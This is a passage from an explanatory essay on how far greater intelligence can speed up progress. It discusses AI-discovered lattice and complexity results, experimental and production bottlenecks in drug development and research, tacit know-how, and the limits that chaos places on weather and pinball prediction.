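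On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model. One presents a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack applies to structured lattices, which underlie several US standards and whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. The attack requires a large quantum computer and takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

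The panel judges that, against the present standards, the new attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise writes that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. An invented example shows how a method can be better in theory and worse in use. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log *n*)³):

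| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,000 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |

The new attack outperforms the older one only at sizes that nobody uses, where neither is practical. Computer scientists call such methods galactic. Most of AI's recent algorithmic discoveries seem to be of this kind, according to *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026). The attack still matters to anyone planning ahead, because it means that longer keys in a structured system add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had thought. CIRG expects improved versions soon and recommends the highest security level that each application can support.

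For unstructured lattices, by contrast, Anthropic found no better quantum or conventional attack on the mainstream systems, and some of the new results strengthen the theory behind those systems. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence that they are secure. The theoretical results are the more durable part of that evidence. The failed search is weaker evidence because a later attempt could succeed, as when Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis in August and a proof followed in November.

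Published papers may also understate what skill can achieve against encryption. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that in late November Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories held unpublished cryptographic breakthroughs. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had restricted access to such findings. Outsiders can't yet judge how practical the attacks are.

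### Does computational complexity put a cap on intelligence?

Some critics of the idea of very powerful AI point to a more general limit. For many useful problems, including scheduling, route planning and some kinds of design, every known method that always finds the best answer takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. If a problem has *n* yes-or-no choices and the only way to solve it is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million. These critics conclude that a far more intelligent machine would face the same limit as people and get only slightly further.

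Nobody has proved that this limit exists. The question, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer that can quickly check a solution could always find one quickly too. Basu and Sabin use the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which is much easier to check than to solve. Most computer scientists believe that finding solutions is harder than checking them, but the question was still open at the end of November 2026.

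AI has proved a statement closely related to that belief. The permanent of a grid of numbers resembles the determinant but has only plus signs. For the 2 × 2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that permanents have no comparably small formulas built from additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that an *n* × *n* permanent needs at least about exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant in the exponent.

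The barrier is real, but the proven minimum is far below the limits of present computers. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the minimum for *n* = 1,000,000 is about 250 trillion operations, which an ordinary computer could do within a day. The best known method takes about 2^1,000,000 operations, and the true minimum could lie anywhere between those two figures.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another supposed barrier, fell in October. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, and reports that an internal Claude model found its core with no human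 input. OpenAI independently proved a similar result.

This made no difference to anyone with a scheduling problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method starts to do better than trying every combination at 2^131,071 variables. That number has more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. So proofs about how problems scale, whether they establish a barrier or remove one, can be correct and still show almost nothing about what an agent could do with problems of a realistic size.

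Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) rejects the argument for several independent reasons. Complexity theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, while real problems are often easier and a good approximate answer may be enough. An AI system can also have more computing power than a brain, and many copies of it can work at once. Small advantages on individual tasks can add up and can decide a contest. The same theorems also apply to people, who still do science and run companies, so the theorems alone don't prevent another agent from doing both much better.

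Route planning also shows how good approximate answers can be. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, and the number of possible routes grows faster than exponentially with the number of cities. Even so, a human programmer, Keld Helsgaun, used a good method to find a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

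Branwen's reply refutes the claim that complexity must stop AI near the human level, since nothing in the theory makes that level special. But the absence of a general cap doesn't show that a particular task has much room for improvement. In Helsgaun's case, a better planner could shorten the trip by less than one part in 2,000.

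## How much do experiments and production hold back a better designer?

A computer can check a program in seconds and even an enormous proof in a day, so better ideas in software and mathematics quickly become better results. Most inventions take longer to test because someone has to build them first, and parts of building and testing take as long for a genius as for anyone else.

### From a design to a working product

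On 11 January 2020, scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Two days later, the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, a trial with 30,000 people began in July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The design took two of the 342 days between publication and authorisation, so a designer who needed no time would have delivered the vaccine two days sooner.

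Much of the remaining time was spent waiting, and better thinking could not have shortened it. Volunteers received their two doses four weeks apart. Then the researchers had to wait for people to fall ill, because only infections could show whether the vaccine protected anyone. The final analysis counted 196 cases of covid, 185 of them among people who had received a placebo. Still, thinking contributed more than the two days spent on the design would suggest, since the design drew on years of research into related viruses.

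Testing a machine doesn't require volunteers, but building and running it still takes time. To test a new turbine blade, a manufacturer has to order the alloy, make moulds, cast and machine the blade, and run it hot for long enough to see whether it cracks. If the alloy arrives three months late, the blade will be three months late too, however good its shape is.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has been developed at a pace closer to medicine's norm than the covid vaccine was. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate drug after about 18 months, in early 2021. In a later trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result was promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. In September 2026, Insilico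 treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators usually require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

The whole path would then take ten or eleven years. Reducing the 18 months of design to nothing would shorten it by about 15%.

### Amodei's five limits

When Amodei proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, he also guessed at what would limit them:

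- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work.
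- **Physical laws.** No skill gets around the speed of light or the minimum energy of computing.

Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time, because a capable enough agent can find ways to reduce them. It might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, build a larger particle accelerator to supply missing data, or redesign clinical trials to involve less bureaucracy. Only physical laws are absolute. He guesses that powerful AI could make biology's most important discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments would still have to be done in sequence and each would take time.

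He bases the tenfold figure on how past discoveries were made. A small number of researchers made most of them, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the projects were cheap. Some discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a feature of bacterial DNA, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

Repeated success is weak evidence, since reputation and funding also contribute to it. CRISPR is a better example, but part of the delay in developing gene editing came from missing data. In 2005 researchers noticed that stretches of CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that bacteria used it for defence. They could see the match only because others had sequenced the viruses. An experiment confirmed the idea in 2007. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had neither the sequences nor the experimental result.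 Greater skill might well have shortened the later step from bacterial defence to gene editing.

### How much time faster thinking saves

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time. The same arithmetic, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any project. If thinking takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

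*1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)*

Suppose a project takes ten years and thinking accounts for 30% of that. Infinitely fast thought still leaves seven years. The table shows how the result changes with the share of thinking:

| Share of time spent thinking | Ten times faster thought | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |
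| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.1 years |

In the first row, nearly all the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, while in the last row much of the gain remains after it. Pure mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table and drug development near the top, which helps explain why AI advanced so much faster in mathematics.

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. But a better thinker may also find a way to skip an experiment, or may produce a better drug in the same seven years. So although the law gives a fair estimate of the gain from speed alone, it may greatly underestimate how much skill can add.

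### When more intelligence stops adding output

Economists have a more general way to describe one input limiting another. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical work, which changes the world, and intelligence, which directs that work. Their example of the difference is a cook and a recipe. If *P* is physical capacity and *I* is intelligence, output is

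*Y = (a × P^r + (1 − a) × I^r)^(1/r)*

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much physical capacity matters, and the exponent *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other. If *r* is above zero, output can keep growing as long as intelligence does. If *r* is below zero, the two inputs are complements, so output levels off when only one of them grows.

With equal weights and an exponent of −1, the formula becomes

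*Y = 2PI / (P + I)*

When *P* and *I* are both 1, output is 1. If *P* stays at 1, raising intelligence (*I*) to 10 gives an output of 1.82, raising it to 100 gives 1.98, and even unlimited intelligence at most doubles output.

Kording and Marinescu's own baseline is less restrictive. They use an exponent of about −0.67 and a physical weight of 0.2, and they also try exponents from −1 to −0.1. The largest possible output in each case, when both inputs start at 1, is *a^(1/r)*:

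| Exponent *r* | Equal weights | Physical weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 |
| −0.67 | about 2.8 | about 11 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | about 10 million |
| Above 0 | no limit | no limit |

Output levels off in the first three rows, but a limit of 10 million would hardly matter. So the claim that intelligence saturates is not very informative until someone measures the exponent and the weight. Nobody has measured this exponent directly. Kording and Marinescu took theirs from estimates of how well machines and workers replace each other in US manufacturing, and they chose the weight to illustrate a possible path for wages.

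Their historical evidence is more informative. The price of computing fell by about half every two years for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, as one would expect if other inputs were holding output back. They also cite the Swedish finding that ability levels off among top earners, but this is weak support because the Finnish data show no such plateau.

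The levelling-off also depends on physical capacity staying fixed. In the United States, capital such as buildings and machines grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. If intelligence were unlimited, and intelligence and physical capacity were complements, output would grow only as fast as physical capacity. A better designer could still raise output a great deal by working out how to build factories faster.

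### Jones's model of research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of formula to the tasks in a research project. People do some of these tasks, and machines, from computers to microscopes, do the others. Jones assumes that about a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, and that a laboratory can move its budget to wherever it helps most.

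An earlier study, which Jones wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, estimated the exponent for hundreds of fields. It was below zero in every one and about −1 in the median field. Those estimates came from differences between human researchers, so they may not carry over exactly to machines. With an exponent of −1, Jones's results reduce to a simple rule. If *u* is the share of present spending that goes on tasks AI can't do, then infinitely good AI can speed up progress by at most

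*1/u²*

One factor of 1/*u* comes from finishing the AI's tasks instantly. The other comes from putting the money saved into the remaining tasks.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | *u* | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
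| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | about 18 |

The first four rows are Jones's own examples, and the last applies the rule to a case that may be more realistic. AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a centrifuge, however good it is at analysing the results. Leaving half of the machine tasks as they are reduces the largest speed-up from 225 to about 18.

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. No matter how good it was, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do to make progress ten times as fast. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up to match. Jones makes the same point about AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It greatly improved one step in drug design, but the other steps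 still take years.

These figures describe progress per dollar, and more money doesn't always make research faster. A laboratory that saves on data analysis can hire more technicians but can't make its mice age faster. Even so, a speed-up far below tenfold could transform living standards. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make people 150 years from now about 50 times as rich as people today.

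### What scientists and programmers report

The first large surveys of AI in research fit the idea that bottlenecks move. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who works 40 hours a week could then do the same work in about 33, a productivity gain of at most 21%. Checking the AI's output uses up part of that gain, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking.

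About 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as running physical experiments and collecting data. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and it measured scientists' beliefs about their work rather than their discoveries.

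Scientists' use of AI supports the same conclusion. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT research plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, that took hours to do reading, hypothesis work and data interpretation that usually take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, but the treatment now has to go through the same kind of trials as rentosertib.

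Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates the overall effect from 207,000 research sessions. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), present AI could roughly double output in computational fields, and future scenarios reach up to 16 times. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic sells the AI, and its estimates are not based on measurements of finished research.

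Gains shrink in software too, even though developers don't have to wait for cells to grow. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. If coding really became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The true figure could be higher, because more coding activity doesn't always mean the same work takes less time.

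More releases may not bring more benefit either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that the same researchers found more new applications across software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Software also needs users' attention, which better programming doesn't supply.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

The most advanced chip factories print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Glass absorbs this light, so the printing machines need mirrors instead of lenses, and only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors good enough. Zeiss says that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. Textbooks explain the physics of such mirrors, but a competitor would lack the details of how to polish, measure and coat them. Zeiss's staff learned those details over decades of trial and error, and the knowledge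 lies partly in their habits and in equipment they built themselves.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Sometimes even experts don't know everything their process depends on. American engineers had trouble in the 2000s when they tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity, which their cleaner modern process removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so the engineers could not have learned this from records and retired workers alone.

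A more able agent might infer more from the same articles than Collins's physicists did and need fewer failed attempts to learn what the articles left out. But it would still need some attempts with real glass or chemicals. Once it had succeeded, it could record every movement and measurement, which human craftsmen rarely do. Unwritten knowledge therefore delays a newcomer's first successful product much more than later ones.

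### Computing power as a laboratory

AI research looks like the field where a better researcher would face the fewest delays, because its experiments run on computers. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that takes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a paper, all on a computer. The paper also cites OpenAI's report of a record number of experiments per active researcher.

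Testing an idea by training a model uses expensive chips for hours or months. If a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, testing 1,000 promising ideas takes ten months, no matter who thought of them. A better researcher can pick the best 100 ideas to test or learn more from each experiment. Small experiments need less chip time, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out takes a large experiment.

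Suppose a small experiment uses a hundredth of the computing power of a large one. The company could then try all 1,000 ideas on small models, using as much computing power as ten large experiments, and test the best 90 at full size in the same month.

If small results usually carried over to large models, one month would achieve most of what ten months would, but if they hardly ever did, the 90 would be little better than a random choice. A researcher who can tell which small results will carry over therefore gets much more out of the same chips, but still has to wait for the large experiments to finish.

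### Choosing better experiments

Even if experiments can't go faster, a better designer can waste fewer of them. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. If better choices raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials, at the same speed, would produce three times as many drugs. Perfect choices could produce at most ten times as many. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this large gain because it measures how long one project takes, not how often projects succeed. Patients would still wait years for the first of the extra drugs.

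The more untested ideas there are, the more valuable it is to choose well which ones to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI's hypothesis without good reason to expect a result. An AI that proposes a thousand ideas but can't rank them mainly adds to the backlog of untested ideas.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked. If each design has an independent 30% chance of working, testing nine gives a 96% chance of at least one success. If each has a 1% chance, reaching the same 96% takes about 320 tests. However, binding is only an early step in developing a drug, and Anthropic says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development are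 in policy and operations.

Predictions in other fields have done worse when specialists examined them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who analysed the structures called them "mostly junk" and suggested that DeepMind's paper reported no new materials. However many designs a system produces, someone has to make and test a fair sample of them to show that it chooses better.

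Better products can also make the trials themselves smaller. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. A common rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo is

*patients in each group ≈ 16 / d²*

where *d* is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, and one that works four times as well needs about 25.

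Safety testing sets a different minimum, because researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A more effective drug doesn't reduce that number, and a trial has to run for two years to detect a side effect that takes two years to appear. Regulators accept less certainty about safety when a drug clearly saves lives, so a large enough benefit can shorten the wait for approval, but the risk of undetected side effects remains.

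### Parallel tests, simulations and robots

Running experiments in parallel saves time but uses more material. Suppose an engineer needs to find at which of 1,000 possible loads a part breaks, and each test takes a week. Testing one part at a time and halving the range after each test takes ten weeks and ten parts. Testing nine at a time cuts the range to a tenth each week, so it takes three weeks and 27 parts. Testing 999 parts at once takes one week, which is the minimum because a single test takes that long.

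A wealthy but unimaginative laboratory could buy those 999 parts too. Skill helps more in deciding which experiments need to wait for the results of others. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, which would allow much of the work to be done in parallel. If he is wrong, his tenfold acceleration becomes much harder to reach.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory often took months or years, but AlphaFold can predict many shapes in minutes. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Where no such collection exists, someone has to do the experiments first. Hall points out that larger and more complex experiments need more complex models, and that the data to train those models is hard to find.

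Robots can run the experiments that remain. A laboratory that runs around the clock operates 168 hours a week instead of 40, so it could do about four times as much with the same equipment, if the equipment and supplies can keep up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a future in which AI systems order physical experiments as they now order computing, and predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how easily they can automate their tests. It also suggests that AI could find suitable patients for clinical trials by searching health records, which would shorten recruitment but not the treatment that follows.

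The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can currently handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Work with animals is much harder to automate. A chemist who can describe each step to a robot may therefore gain a great deal from better designs within a few years, but studies of ageing in mice will still take as long as the mice take to age.

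## How far ahead can chaotic systems be predicted?

Money can ease many of the constraints that slow a designer, for instance by paying for a second laboratory. It helps much less with predicting chaotic systems, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon three months from now, and a more skilled forecaster with the same measurements wouldn't know either. How far ahead anyone can predict depends on how fast the errors grow, and this limit matters more when an agent needs the forecast.

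### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error *e₀*, which then grows at a constant rate *k*. After a time *t*, the error is

*e = e₀ × exp(kt)*

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance *a*. Setting *e* equal to *a*, dividing by *e₀* and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

*t = (1/k) × ln(a / e₀)*

If errors double every *T* days, this is the same as *T* × log₂(*a*/*e₀*). Take a doubling time of 1.5 days, a starting error of 0.1 °C and a user who has no use for a forecast that is wrong by 3.2 °C. The error can double five times before it reaches the tolerance, so the horizon is 7.5 days. Better thermometers extend it as follows:

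| Starting error | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 7.5 days |
| 0.01 °C | 12.5 days |
| 0.001 °C | 17.5 days |
| 0.0001 °C | 22.4 days |

Measuring ten times more accurately extends the prediction by about five days, and measuring a thousand times more accurately extends it by about fifteen. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns.

The formula applies to a forecaster whose equations are perfect. Flawed equations shorten the forecast by further days, which a more skilful forecaster can regain by improving the equations. Skill can also help to work out the starting state from the available readings. Beyond that, only better instruments help, and they belong to *x* in *Y = f(s, x)*.

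### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless table. The ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least *d/R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, the paths are at least

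*d × 2L/R = d × (2 × 5)/2 = 5d*

apart, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

*10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 metres*

That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk might miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the path for more than 12 bounces.

The exact number of bounces is open to question, because Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics, while Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows more precision for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second could in principle start with an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. This hardly weakens the argument, since predicting the ten extra bounces requires ten million times more precision.

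Predictions can still improve somewhat before they reach this limit. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow only about three predictable bounces. A much better engineer could predict four or perhaps seven times as many, but not a hundred times as many.

### What is proved and what is analogy

The pinball proof applies to an ideal table. Heninger argues that a real table, with its slope and moving bumpers, must be even harder to predict. That argument is reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover real tables.

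Heninger and Johnson use chaos to support a much broader claim, that some tasks people care about have low ceilings, including predicting one another. They think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behavior inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which gets weaker as the systems get larger:

| System | Evidence | What it supports |
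|---|---|---|
| Ideal pinball table | Geometry | A maximum number of bounces for a given starting error |
| Neurons and small networks | Experiments on squid, lobsters, guinea pigs and other animals | Chaos in some conditions, regular behavior in others |
| Whole brain | Electrical recordings | Chaos during epileptic seizures, with dispute about normal activity |
| Society | Studies of traffic and, less convincingly, financial markets | Chaos in some traffic flows |

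In one experiment on guinea-pig neurons, forecast errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so measuring the neurons a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by at most a tenth of a second. But chaos among neurons can average out before it affects what a person does. A commuter who catches the 8:15 train every morning will probably catch it tomorrow, whatever any single neuron does. Nobody knows how often the chaos doesn't average out.

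AI Impacts says it has "little expertise" on societies and leaves historians to debate whether one person can have a lasting effect on history. To apply the horizon formula to a country, someone would have to define an error in its starting state and measure how fast that error grows, and AI Impacts reports no such measurement. The pinball proof doesn't show that politics is unpredictable, though it may well be. The records of people who forecast political events are better evidence.

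### Lorenz and the two-week limit

Weather is the best-tested case. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements of the atmosphere eventually stop extending the forecast, whereas under the simple formula they always extend it. Weather includes motions of every size, from continent-wide waves to single clouds. Errors in the smaller motions grow faster and spread to the larger ones.

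Suppose errors in storms take 7 days to ruin a forecast of the planet's largest weather patterns. Errors in the next smaller motions take half as long to ruin the forecast of the storms, and so on down. Someone who measures everything down to the storms, but not the storms themselves, gets a horizon of 7 days. Measuring the storms too adds 3.5 days, and the next size down adds 1.75. Even perfect measurement of ever smaller motions can't take the total past

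*7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days*

The figures are invented, but Lorenz's argument has this form. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this limit on prediction, because ordinary chaos sets no such limit. Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere behaves this way. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes only that it "seems" impossible to predict past a fixed horizon, however small the starting error.

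The usual two-week estimate is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes a recollection that the figure became controversial and that there is "no reason that it is a fixed number", since the limit should vary with region and kind of weather. Vonich and Hakim cite later simulations in which the limit is about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

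Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for the limit by running ICON, a conventional physics-based weather model, with starting errors ranging from today's level down to a thousandth of it. Reducing the errors to a tenth of today's level extended the forecast horizon about as much as the simple formula predicts. Below that, smaller errors grew faster, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how large an error the user will tolerate. The accepted explanation is that tiny errors near thunderstorms scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, then spread to the largest weather systems.

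An earlier study by Selz and colleagues, which Hakim (2025) summarises, put the limit at about 17 days, five more than the leading European model then achieved. At the recent rate of improvement, forecasters would reach that limit in 40 to 50 years. The simple formula also gives five extra days for one tenfold improvement in measurement. If Selz and colleagues are right, the next two tenfold improvements would add almost nothing, although the table of thermometers shows them adding ten more days.

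### Can AI models see a month ahead?

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they outperform the best conventional models on many measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. So even in a chaotic system, there was still some room for a better method to improve predictions.

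Vonich and Hakim think there may be much more. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to produce forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, then repeatedly adjusted each starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the starting state, yet they reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of more precise runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

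The method uses the later weather to choose the starting state, so these weren't real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim offer them as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if the butterfly effect ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should let the model follow the real weather for a month.

The adjustments might instead have made up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), tested the explanation more directly on 36 dates:

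| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| Model only, separately for each day | 87% |

Changing the model works almost as well as changing the starting state, so a close fit doesn't show whether the model or the starting state was wrong. The result in the last row worried Vonich and Hakim most, because a method that flexible may simply be fitting one particular stretch of weather. They write that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier reading of the 30-day result. Some of the improvement may still be real. When they kept only the changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. But both models were trained on the same record of past weather and may share its faults.

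Selz and Craig raise a different objection, that AI models are unreliable for answering this question. They tested six, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as though better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others, errors grew quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise, which in two models disappeared on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent probabilistic AI models also reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly.

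Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain how a model can miss the effect and still forecast well. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the model learns their average influence on larger ones without reproducing their rapid error growth. AI models trained on complete data from a simplified system did show rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Similarly, a version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time behaves more like a physical model than the 24-hour version, but its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

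GraphCast is therefore weak evidence against Lorenz's two-week limit. That doesn't prove the limit is real, because the evidence for it also comes mostly from models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, and that slow, planet-sized patterns can stay predictable for longer. For ordinary day-to-day weather, about two weeks is still the best-supported estimate. A run of accurate forecasts issued a month ahead would overturn it, but Vonich and Hakim don't yet know how to find the starting states such forecasts would need in advance.

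### Steering without a long forecast

Averages often stay predictable after the details have become unpredictable. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris for a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A water company can plan a reservoir from average rainfall without knowing which days will be wet. Heninger and Johnson point out two exceptions. In some chaotic systems the averages drift unpredictably, and others can settle into any of several lasting patterns, depending on how they start.

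An agent that can keep intervening needs even less foresight. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will lean in a minute's time, but can keep it upright by moving the hand whenever it starts to tip. If an error grows by a factor *g* between corrections, and each correction reduces it to *c*, it never exceeds

*g × c*

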